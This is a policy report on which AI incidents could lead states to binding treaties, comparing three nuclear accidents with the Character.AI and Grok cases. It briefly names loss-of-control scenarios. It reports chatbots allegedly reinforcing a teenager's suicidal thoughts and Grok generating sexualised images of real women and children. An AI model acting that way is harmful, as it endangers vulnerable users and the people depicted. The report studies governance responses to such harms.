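# Which kinds of AI incidents could move states toward binding agreements

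## How an incident can lead to a binding agreement

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an artificial intelligence system causes or nearly causes harm. Governments have held summits and issued declarations about AI for years, but the United States and China, which lead the field, have made no treaty limiting frontier models (the most capable models at a given time). Some researchers expect that only a serious incident will change this. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that rapid progress may become possible only once inaction does governments and companies too much harm to ignore. The idea has historical precedent, but states have also failed to agree on anything after many disasters, so much depends on the kind of incident and on what governments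 have ready when it comes.

### What states can commit to

A binding agreement creates obligations under international law. A state that breaks one is legally responsible to the other parties, even where no court has power to hear the case. A political commitment is a public promise without legal force, so a government that breaks one loses only some of its reputation.

Summit statements are political agreements. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they took on no legal duties. Two governments can also set up a communication channel by naming the officials who will talk in an emergency and the line they will use. Such an arrangement can be political or legally binding, but either way it doesn't require anyone to build less AI or test it more. The Moscow–Washington hotline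 of 1963 rested on a binding memorandum. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 rests, as far as the public record shows, on parallel statements.

A negotiating mandate is a decision by a group of states to start talks on a stated subject, often with a deadline. The states commit to the talks, but each can still reject the result. The long-running talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons work under such a mandate.

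A treaty normally binds a state once the state has ratified it and enough others have done the same for it to enter into force. Signing it normally signals an intention to join, and in the meantime obliges the state only to do nothing that would defeat the treaty's purpose. In the United States, ratifying a formal treaty requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Many negotiators prefer to start with a framework convention, which sets out general duties, and add stricter protocols later. Each protocol is a separate treaty that binds only the states that accept it.

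The fastest binding instrument is a mandatory resolution of the United Nations Security Council. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all member states agree to carry out the Council's decisions, so a resolution can bind 193 countries within days, without ratification. It needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members. The United States and China are both permanent members, so this route is open only when both support the resolution or at least do not object to it.

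A document is binding if the states undertook obligations under international law in it, whatever its title. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were a binding agreement, because the ministers had recorded commitments in them. Diplomats who want to avoid a binding agreement therefore choose verbs that don't express obligation.

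### Where things stood in December 2026

The only existing treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. It counted 21 signatories when Albania signed in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and a late October copy of the Dutch government's treaty register lists the same number (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but not China. Only the European Union had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026.

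That is too few for the convention to take effect. According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention needs five ratifications, including three from member states of the Council of Europe, and three months must then pass. The European Union is not a member state, so all three member-state ratifications were still missing. Even if enough governments ratified in December 2026, the convention could not enter into force before April 2027.

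The Council of Europe's (2024) AI convention would not limit frontier models much. It requires parties to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 applies the convention in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, each party declares whether it will apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". The article also excludes national defence and most research on unreleased systems, and it lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. The convention would therefore probably not cover a laboratory that lost control of an unreleased model, or an army whose drone fired on the wrong target. States could still attach stricter agreements to it, since its preamble provides for further instruments on specific issues.

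The United States and China have made only political commitments to each other on AI. Their September 2026 summit in Washington ended "without a formal AI agreement" (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump afterwards told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China.

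In a television interview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more definite understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026, carried from Reuters). A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It has no text, no definition of "major" and no way to check compliance, so it ranks near the bottom of the scale of commitments. The two presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

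### How an event changes what governments will accept

Political scientists call the kind of event that could move governments further a focusing event. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines it as an event that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, strikes a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. The definition covers near-misses as well as catastrophes, but several plausible AI incidents fit it badly. Job losses spread over years are not sudden, and the public may not learn of an accident inside a company's laboratory for months. Birkland studied American earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that such events do most to change policy where organised groups are ready to make use of them. His cases all involved domestic politics, where a legislature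 can outvote objectors, whereas no legislature has that power over states.

Attention is therefore only a first step, and AI may no longer lack it. In March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues could still describe AI as a peripheral concern for decision-makers. By November, the presidents of the two leading AI powers had discussed superintelligence in person, but their talks produced only a phrase about guardrails. An incident adds a deadline, because a government has to announce something when its citizens have just died or it has just rescued its banks.

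An incident next changes how states judge the risks of doing nothing. In ordinary times, Wilkinson and colleagues argue, the United States has no reason to restrict its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it chooses. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Smaller countries fear losing access to the technology. Each state is weighing the certain drawbacks of an agreement against harms that are only forecast. An incident makes some of those harms real. The effect is strongest when the harm crossed a border, because domestic regulation cannot then prevent a repetition.

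An incident also makes an agreement harder to block. In a forum that works by consensus, a single government can stop an agreement, and within a government, a ministry or a well-connected industry can often do the same. They usually do this quietly, but after a disaster the objector has to defend the refusal in public and loses allies. This is the weakest part of the argument, because some objections are not a matter of political convenience. An accident would not reduce China's worry about outsiders handling model weights, for example. If the accident looked like the work of a rival, both sides would also have new reasons to arm and fewer reasons to disclose information.

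The last step is to agree on a text. Officials under pressure reach for what somebody has already written, so Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks with agreed red lines, in modules that governments could adopt separately. Many proposals already exist, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed those that researchers and campaigners had published since 2023. Most set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model and regulate everything above it. Computation suits this purpose because it depends on physical chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain and which inspectors can find and count. It is also a rough guide to what a model can do.

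The proposals disagree about where to set the threshold for training computation. Scholefield and colleagues report thresholds of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of training), a ten-thousandfold range. Some proposals add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could develop models, and a few add a third, above which nobody could. Their own proposal would have a network of national AI safety institutes audit developers above the threshold, with authority to pause projects that posed unacceptable risks. A foreign ministry looking for a draft in the week after an incident would find that the proposals largely agree on the structure of an agreement but not on the threshold, its most important number. These drafts also suit only one kind of incident. A cap on training computation is a natural response to a frontier model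 that escapes control, but it has little relevance to an exchange of fire between two navies.

The result need not be a treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that crises often produce some kind of governance but do not reliably produce good governance. They cite the responses to the Chernobyl accident, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 as successes, but of these only Chernobyl led to binding conventions. The other two still brought real changes. The financial crisis led to the Financial Stability Board, whose charter creates no legal obligations, and to the Basel III banking rules, which are standards for national regulators to put into their own law. WannaCry strengthened national cyber agencies and helped to clarify norms.

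### Four kinds of incident

Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose using an AI system, as when a small group uses a model to engineer a pathogen. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside its operators' limits and they cannot promptly stop it. An economic shock could be a market collapse set off by automated trading, a failure at one of the few companies whose models banks and hospitals depend on, or rapid job losses. In a military accident, an AI system misidentifies a target or misreads a movement, and the forces of two states clash although neither government decided to fight.

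These four types overlap with a common three-part division of AI risks into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk, which Wilkinson and colleagues take from the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025. Malfunction there covers both a runaway model and a misfiring weapon. It helps to separate the two when considering the politics of an agreement, because different people carry the blame and different officials would negotiate. Real events may not fit a single type. A cyberattack can start a market panic, and investigators may need months to learn whether a person or a program took the decisive step. Within each type, the prospects for an agreement also depend on the particular event, including the scale of the harm, how clearly AI caused it, and whether the blame falls on one rival.

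### Telling a cause from a coincidence

A trigger is an incident after which states start or conclude an agreement that they would not have made at that time without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the incident, so historians have to rely on indirect signs, starting with timing. If negotiators already had a mandate and were making steady progress before the incident, it may not have affected the agreement.

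An agreement that follows an incident can easily be mistaken for a result of it. Governments adopted the Council of Europe's convention on AI in May 2024, after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 had set off a wave of public alarm. That alarm did not start the negotiations. The organisation had set up a committee to study such a treaty in 2019, and a second committee, set up to negotiate it, had begun work early in 2022. The alarm may still have hurried the drafting or altered some clauses.

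The hotline between Moscow and Washington is a better candidate. The United States had proposed a rapid link between heads of government in the spring of 1962, without result. That October, during the Cuban missile crisis, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The two governments signed the hotline memorandum in June 1963. The idea predated the crisis, but the crisis made both governments more willing to act on it. The terms also addressed the exact failure that the crisis had exposed, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Both leaders stayed in office throughout, so a change of leadership does not explain the agreement.

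Officials' statements about their motives are weaker evidence that an incident led to a treaty than they seem. A minister who has wanted a treaty for years will cite the latest disaster as the reason for it, and so will one who gave way for an unrelated reason. It is stronger evidence if a government refused a particular clause before the incident and accepted it afterwards, while little else changed. Comparing similar accidents also helps. If states concluded a treaty after only one of three such accidents, the accident alone cannot explain the treaty. A list of treaties and the disasters that preceded them cannot show this, because it omits the disasters that were not followed by a treaty.

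## Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Governments responded differently to three nuclear power plant accidents that drew worldwide attention. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, they concluded no new treaty. After the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, they adopted two treaties within five months and several more over the next two decades. After the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, they endorsed a non-binding action plan. Stephen Burns, a US nuclear regulator who worked on the response to all three accidents, compares their legal effects in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 101* (2018). Because the technology was much the same each time, the differences between the accidents give some idea of what leads states to adopt binding agreements after an incident.

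### Chernobyl

Early on 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl's fourth reactor ran a test to see how long its turbines could power the cooling pumps if the plant lost electricity. They had switched off the automatic shutdown systems, and the reactor became unstable. When they began to shut it down, the control rods caused a power surge, and explosions threw fuel and graphite out of the building. Radioactive material escaped for about ten days, and the wind carried some of it over Belarus, Russia, Scandinavia and other parts of Europe.

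The Soviet government warned no other country. On 28 April, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected unusually high radiation, which turned out to come from abroad. After Swedish inquiries, Moscow confirmed that evening that an accident had happened, but it gave few details. On 5 May the leaders of the G7 countries, meeting in Tokyo, urged Moscow to supply the information they and others had requested. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, did not address the public about the accident until 14 May. He accused Western governments of exploiting it for political gain, but in the same speech he said the Soviet Union was open to stronger international rules on notification, assistance and plant safety.

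Negotiators could meet at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, where both superpowers were already members. Within a month of the accident, its board had set out steps toward two treaties, and experts began work on the texts in July. At a meeting in Vienna in late August, Soviet specialists gave a detailed account of the accident. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, a special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted one convention on early notification of nuclear accidents and another on assistance after them.

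The notification convention took effect on 27 October 1986 and the assistance convention on 26 February 1987. The notification convention needed only three states to accept it to take effect, and a state could do so by signature alone.

Burns finds several reasons for the speed of the negotiations besides the political will that the accident created. The negotiators dealt only with warning and assistance, and so avoided a quarrel over the defects of Soviet reactors. They could start from guidelines the IAEA had issued on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. They also used what the nuclear lawyer Carlton Stoiber calls "weasel words", which left each state wide discretion over what to report and what to do.

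### What the treaties after Chernobyl require

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law copy) requires a state to give warning when an accident there releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the material may cross a border in amounts that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The state must "forthwith" notify the countries at risk and the IAEA of what happened, when and where. It must then send the information it has on the cause, the composition of the release, the weather, radiation readings and its own protective measures.

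This duty has large gaps. The state where the accident happens judges for itself whether the release matters to its neighbours. Burns, drawing on the German lawyer Norbert Pelzer, therefore wonders whether the Soviet Union would have notified anyone in April 1986 even if the convention had been in force. The convention covers reactors, nuclear fuel, waste and radioisotopes but not nuclear weapons, and under Article 3 states may choose whether to report other accidents. Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of both when it joins. The NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* now lists 136 parties, including the United States, Russia and China.

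The assistance convention requires states to cooperate so that help arrives quickly after a nuclear accident. A state that receives a request must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms, but it doesn't have to help.

Neither treaty limited how states build or run reactors. Governments did not take up that subject until 1990, when European Community governments proposed a conference on it, which led to the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994. The Soviet Union had dissolved by then, and Burns counts this among the developments that revived the idea. The convention commits states to general safety principles rather than detailed technical standards. Each state reports every three years on the safety of its plants, and the other parties review the report, but they cannot punish a state for poor results.

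Some lawyers called this arrangement toothless. Three IAEA lawyers judged it more favorably in the NEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). They found that many states had begun to publish their reports and that every country with an operating nuclear power plant had joined by 2005. However, their own agency supports the process they were assessing.

Compensation was harder still. The Soviet Union had joined neither of the two existing treaties on liability for nuclear damage, so a Swedish farmer with contaminated land had little chance of winning an enforceable judgment against it. In 1988 governments adopted a protocol linking the two treaties, after attempts dating back to 1963. They also discussed making states liable for accidents, but the 1997 revision of one of the treaties dealt mainly with the liability of plant operators.

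### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island's second reactor stuck open while the control-room instruments showed it as closed. The operators did not realise that the reactor was losing coolant, and their actions made the accident worse. Part of the core melted. For several days engineers feared a hydrogen explosion, and the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. The radioactive release was small, giving a dose of about one millisievert at the edge of the site, less than most people receive from natural sources in a year.

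The political effects of Three Mile Island were much larger than its radioactive release. The United States overhauled its emergency planning and the oversight of its plants, and the industry set up its own inspection body. Sweden held a referendum in 1980 and decided to phase out its reactors. Just Security, an American law and policy site, cites an analysis that links the accident to a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide. Public alarm was strong enough to change policy, but the changes were in energy and regulation, where each government could act alone.

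After Three Mile Island, other governments had little to demand of Washington. No significant radiation had reached them, so they had no victims to compensate, and American authorities could correct the faults under American law. Governments also saw plant safety as a domestic matter. Ships and aircraft had long been subject to binding international safety rules, but a reactor stays in one country, as the NEA's 2006 report notes.

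By early 1982 the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States had jointly proposed that the IAEA convene officials to draft a convention on nuclear safety cooperation and emergency assistance. The agency's members expected a binding text to take too long, so they chose to begin with advisory guidelines, which negotiators turned into treaties in 1986. Wilkinson and colleagues write that Cold War tensions had blocked such conventions before Chernobyl. The NEA's account suggests that a lack of urgency mattered at least as much, since the United States itself was asking for a treaty.

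The best evidence that Chernobyl was a trigger is that governments had already considered a treaty on nearly the same subject, in the same organisation, and accepted something weaker. Four years later, after the accident, they completed a treaty within months.

Three Mile Island also showed the value of reporting near-misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The same kind of valve had stuck at plants in Ohio and Switzerland, where operators recognised the problem in time. The staff at Three Mile Island did not know about either case. Western governments agreed in 1983 to share reports of such events, but only through a non-binding recommendation.

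### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and a tsunami struck north-eastern Japan and killed more than 15,000 people. Waves of up to 15 metres flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and disabled all but one of its backup generators. Three reactors lost cooling, which badly damaged their fuel, and hydrogen explosions wrecked parts of the site. Japan eventually extended its evacuation to up to 30 kilometres from the plant.

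Only Chernobyl and Fukushima have reached the highest level of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale. The rating depends on how much radioactive material escapes, not on which country it lands in. Burns reports that Fukushima caused no significant releases outside Japan and no early deaths from radiation. Japan contacted the IAEA within about an hour and a half of the earthquake, as the 1986 notification convention was meant to ensure. Foreign governments therefore could not complain of widespread contamination at home or of official silence.

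All 151 member states of the IAEA endorsed its action plan on 22 September 2011. The plan's twelve headings included safety assessments, stronger peer reviews and better emergency preparation. It also asked governments to consider amending the existing treaties, and a few tried. Russia proposed requiring states to report specified details of an accident within 24 hours, but too few parties to the notification convention supported even holding a conference on it.

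In 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have required new reactors to be designed to prevent long-term contamination outside the plant, and would have applied the same objective to existing reactors. More than two thirds of the parties voted to hold a conference on the amendment, with only Canada and the United States against. When the conference met in February 2015, Russia, the United States and other major nuclear powers did not support the amendment. Opponents argued that it added nothing to the existing text, would take years to ratify and could leave different parties under different rules. The conference adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The European Union had already put a similar objective into a binding directive for its members in 2014, which shows that such a rule could be drafted.

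Burns does not see this outcome as a failure. In his view, changes to technical standards and emergency measures were more useful than new treaty language, and national regulators could make them sooner. Binding law did change once later, in April 2015, when a convention on supplementary compensation for nuclear damage, adopted in 1997, took effect after Japan joined it.

### Six features of an incident

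The three accidents suggest six features to look for in an AI incident.

Scale is the harm an incident does or, for a near-miss, the harm that experts agree it could have done. The relevant figures are those available in the first weeks, when ministers decide how to respond. By July 1986 radiation had killed 28 people at Chernobyl, fewer than die in many air crashes. But the authorities evacuated about 115,000 people that year, and nobody yet knew how many cancers would follow.

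Attribution is clear when governments agree, based on evidence that outsiders can check, on where an incident began and who was running the system. If a government was behind the incident, clear attribution also includes state attribution, which means publicly holding that government responsible.

"Effects across borders" means transboundary harm, which originates in one state's territory and affects another's. One can judge this by asking whether a second country suffered damage that its own laws could not have prevented. Alarm abroad is not enough, even if it changes policy, as Three Mile Island did in Sweden without harming anyone there.

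An incident is visible if the public and foreign governments learn of it within days. Visibility is most reliable when they can detect the incident without help from those responsible, as Sweden did with radiation detectors after Chernobyl. No comparable instrument exists for detecting an AI model that slips out of its developer's control on a private network.

A technology is plainly the cause of harm if a sceptical official would accept that the harm would not have happened without it. For AI, this means showing that an AI system, and not something else, produced the harm (causal attribution). Fukushima was a mixed case. The earthquake and tsunami caused nearly all the deaths, but critics in Japan called the nuclear accident a "man-made disaster" because of weak regulation.

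The sixth feature is that no single rival carries the blame. After such a no-fault incident, the leader of each major power could say that the same thing might have happened at home, and could sign an agreement without admitting guilt.

| Feature | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Partial meltdown, tiny release | Vast release, mass evacuation | Very large release, mass evacuation |
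| Clear attribution | Yes | Yes, once Moscow confirmed it | Yes |
| Effects across borders | None of consequence | Contamination across Europe | None of consequence |
| Visibility | Immediate | After two days, through Sweden | Immediate |
| Cause plainly the technology | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| No single rival to blame | Yes, in practice | No | Yes |
| International result | Guidelines | Two treaties in five months, more later | Action plan, failed amendments |

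Chernobyl differs most sharply from Three Mile Island and Fukushima in its effects across borders. It was also larger than Three Mile Island, but less clearly larger than Fukushima. All three accidents became widely known and had clear attribution, so comparing them cannot show whether publicity or attribution matters. Both still belong on the list because governments can hardly agree on a remedy for something they haven't heard of or cannot explain, and because disputes over the origin of COVID-19 made cooperation harder.

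Three cases are too few to establish how much each of the six features matters. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and one of those works warns against generalising from a single case. The earlier accidents also affected the responses to later ones. Three Mile Island led to the guidelines that negotiators used after Chernobyl, and the treaties after Chernobyl left less for governments to do after Fukushima. If Fukushima had come first, with the same winds and the same prompt warning, it might have led to the notification treaty. Analysts can therefore use the six features as questions to ask about an incident, but not as a formula for predicting a treaty.

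### Why blaming Moscow did not prevent a treaty

Chernobyl lacks the sixth feature, because there was a rival to blame. The reactor and its operators were Soviet, and the Soviet government had kept silent while fallout drifted over neighbouring countries. Western leaders said so publicly, while the Cold War was still under way. Three Mile Island and Fukushima, where there was no rival to blame, led to no treaty. From these three cases alone, one might conclude that blaming a rival makes a treaty more likely.

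A better explanation is that blame affected what the treaties covered more than whether states agreed to them. The 1986 conventions placed the same duties on every party and dealt only with future accidents, so the Soviet Union could sign them without accepting a judgment of its conduct. Negotiators left out rules on reactor design, which would have been a judgment of Soviet engineering. Governments took up plant safety seriously only as the Soviet Union was breaking up, and even then they agreed only on principles and peer review.

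The blame was also easier for the Soviet Union to accept because nobody thought it had contaminated Sweden on purpose, and its own citizens were the main victims. Gorbachev wanted an agreement too, or at least saw more to gain from offering one than from staying silent. An AI-assisted attack by a rival government would be deliberate, and its main victims would be in another country. Chernobyl therefore suggests that an accident can lead to a treaty even when one power is at fault, but it provides little evidence about whether deliberate harm would do the same.

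### The event and its setting

The six features do not cover the state of the world when an incident happens, which explains much of why Chernobyl led to binding agreements. In 1986 the IAEA could bring both superpowers into negotiations, a draft text already existed, the Soviet leader was willing to deal, and no general treaty required states to warn their neighbours. By the time of Fukushima in 2011, the IAEA had more members and more experience, but a general treaty already required such warnings.

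Published lists of conditions tend to mix features of the event with features of its setting. One list concerns AI warning shots, which are events short of global catastrophe that make a larger future danger believable. It comes from a comparison of nuclear accidents, the ozone treaty and COVID-19, and has five conditions: existing institutions with the capacity to act, clear attribution, harm across borders, political alignment and available solutions. Only clear attribution and harm across borders describe the event. The other three describe the setting, and can be present for years without a treaty or absent when a disaster happens.

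Wilkinson and colleagues name four characteristics of the events most likely to lead to lasting governance: a clear and undeniable problem, harm that affects all major powers equally, respected technical experts in the sector, and existing institutions for coordination. The last two describe the setting rather than the event itself. Equal harm is a stricter test than transboundary harm, and they draw it largely from the 2008 financial crisis. Chernobyl would have failed this test, because the fallout did far more damage in the Soviet Union and Europe than in the United States, Japan or China. The United States and the other nuclear powers still took part in the 1986 negotiations.

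The distinction matters in practice because governments can prepare the setting but cannot choose the event. It also helps readers avoid wrongly concluding from Chernobyl that an existing agency is enough, since the IAEA existed during all three accidents but led governments to new treaties only after Chernobyl.

At the end of 2026, draft agreements on AI exist, and the United Nations has a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on the subject. But no organisation has both the United States and China as members, along with technical staff and long experience in drafting AI treaties. The legal gap is as wide as the one that Chernobyl exposed, since no treaty in force specifically obliges a government to warn others when an AI system under its jurisdiction causes an accident.

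## Chatbot deaths and AI-made sexual images

Two AI cases help show whether crossing borders matters as much for harm from software as it did for Chernobyl's fallout. In the United States, several families have blamed companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, for the deaths of their children. In January 2026, people in many countries used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. Both harms were serious and public, and a known company ran the system in each case. Governments sued, blocked or investigated those companies but did not start treaty talks.

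### Character.AI and the American states

Character.AI lets users talk to chatbots that play characters, including celebrities, cartoon figures and therapists. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with one of them, and his mother sued the company that October. The suit alleged that the chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Families in other states brought similar cases. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had hired its founders and licensed its technology, agreed to settle several of the cases, so no jury decided whether a chatbot had caused those deaths.

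State legislatures passed laws while the suits were pending. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires companion services to look for signs of suicidal thinking, refer users to crisis services and remind them regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, adds break reminders for minors and lets injured users sue. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI the same month. Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in 2025.

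Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Two days later, 40 attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to deal with child safety and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) points out that this filing was only a notice reserving the states' rights. The attorneys general worried that a buyer could remove the limits on minors, since these were voluntary. In November, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of users' chats. The company announced in early December that a bidder had won the platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that it would not transfer the accounts or data of under-18s.

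All of this stayed inside the United States because American authorities could reach everything they needed. The company, its records, the families who sued and the bankruptcy court were all there. Character.AI also had users abroad, but their governments could regulate the service in their own markets. Australia's online safety regulator, for instance, brought companion chatbots under its codes on content harmful to children. The deaths also occurred separately over years, and the cause of each was disputed, so foreign ministries were never under pressure to respond by a certain date.

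### Grok in January 2026

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, a company founded by Elon Musk, and works inside his social network X. In late December 2025, a trend spread among X users of replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to put the women in bikinis. Grok then posted the altered pictures publicly. Some users asked for bruises or sexual poses, and some of the pictures showed children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives an estimate of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample.

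Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia a day later and the Philippines on 16 January, but none kept the block for long. The Philippines announced within a week that it would lift its block, after xAI agreed to remove the pornographic and deepfake features for the local market, as The Sun Malaysia reported in *Philippines lifts ban on Musk's Grok AI after content changes*. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and promised close monitoring. Indonesia followed on 1 February, "on a conditional basis and under strict supervision", according to a ministry statement quoted in the Jakarta Post article *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026).

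Other governments investigated without blocking access. The British media regulator, Ofcom, opened an inquiry on 12 January into whether X had protected people in the UK from content that is illegal there, as Engadget reported in *UK regulator Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X over CSAM scandal*. The European Commission opened its own inquiry later that month under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Investigators searched X's Paris offices in February. Ireland's data protection authority and California's attorney general also opened inquiries, and in June Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok had broken Canadian law.

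These inquiries moved slowly. By mid-October, Ofcom had only reached the stage of deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The Commission had not decided its case when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December.

Regulators worked in parallel mainly because they already had the powers they needed. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had blocked sites before over pornography, gambling and illegal sales, and the Lowy Institute's *What the Grok bans in Southeast Asia tell us about AI governance* describes the Grok bans as a new use of existing statutes. Each government could impose a block in a day, then offer to lift it in exchange for changes to the product. A treaty would have taken years, and it could have bound the United States, xAI's home state, only with its consent. The United States was leaning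 against such regulation. Vergnolle describes intense American pressure on European regulators to enforce the Digital Services Act less, and one member of Congress called for sanctions on Britain if it banned X.

The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime already requires its parties to criminalise child sexual abuse images, including realistic artificial ones, although a party may opt out of covering artificial images. But the treaty targets the people who make and share such images, and sets no safety standards for the AI systems they use.

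In February, 61 data protection and privacy authorities backed a joint statement, as the EDPB reported in *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy*. The authorities reminded companies of the laws that already applied to them, but the statement created no new obligations between states. Tech Policy Press's *Privacy regulators in 61 countries back enforcement against AI deepfakes* reads it as placing such images within existing privacy mandates.

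### Contained, repeated and spillover harm

Harm from an AI system can follow three patterns. Contained harm starts and stays in one state. Repeated harm occurs in many states, but each state can deal with its own share. Spillover harm crosses borders, and the affected government cannot reach its source.

A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose State A suffers 100 cases of harm a year, and a safety rule prevents 80 percent of the cases that come from sources a government can reach. In the spillover pattern, 90 of A's cases come from systems in State B.

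| Pattern | A's cases with no rule | If only A adopts the rule | If both adopt it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contained | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Repeated | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Spillover | 100 | 92 | 20 |

A gets the full benefit of its rule, whatever B does, if the harm is contained or repeated. But when harm spills over, A's rule covers only 10 cases and prevents 8 of them.

State B may have little reason to help. Suppose the same systems cause 10 cases a year inside B, the rule would prevent 8 of them, and complying would burden B as much as 30 cases would. B will refuse, although the rule would prevent 80 cases across the two countries, 72 of them in A. An agreement can change this if A offers B something worth more than 22 cases, and A still gains if the offer is worth less than 72. Treaties exist to make bargains of this kind, but A has nothing to bargain over in the other two patterns.

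For software, which pattern applies depends on whether the affected state can stop the harm at its own border, not on where the servers are. An American company ran Grok, but Indonesia could cut off access to it overnight, which a country downwind of a reactor accident cannot do with fallout. By this test, Character.AI was a case of repeated harm, and Grok mostly was too.

Some of Grok's harm crossed borders. Indonesia's block on Grok would not stop a user in Texas from uploading a photograph of a woman in Jakarta. Indonesia could have blocked X as well, but that would have hidden the resulting image only from people in Indonesia. A fix "for the local market" would also leave users abroad able to make such images. How much of the harm crossed borders is unknown, because the best-known counts sorted the images by how explicit they were or how old the subjects looked, not by where users and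 victims lived. It evidently didn't trouble governments enough for them to want more than the blocks and inquiries could achieve.

### The law of transboundary harm

The Trail Smelter arbitration set an early rule in international law for harm that crosses borders. From the 1920s, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Washington's legislature could not regulate a Canadian smelter, and in 1935 Canada and the United States sent the dispute to arbitration. In awards issued in 1938 and 1941, the tribunal ordered Canada to pay compensation and set limits on the smelter's emissions. It also stated a general principle that no state may use its territory, or allow others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The injury had to be of "serious consequence" and proved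 by "clear and convincing evidence".

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, developed this principle in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. The articles cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm abroad, including a low probability of disaster. The state where the activity takes place must require prior authorisation and a risk assessment. It must also notify the states likely to be affected, consult them about prevention if they ask, and warn them without delay in an emergency. The General Assembly has commended the articles to governments, but states have not turned them into a treaty. The core duty to prevent serious environmental harm abroad still binds states as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as obligatory. The International Court of Justice confirmed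 this in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill.

The duty is one of due diligence, so a state has to take the measures a reasonable government would take given the size of the risk. It doesn't breach the duty merely because harm occurs. A government that licensed a dangerous plant, inspected it and enforced the rules could be blameless after an explosion, but one that knew of the danger and did nothing would be at fault.

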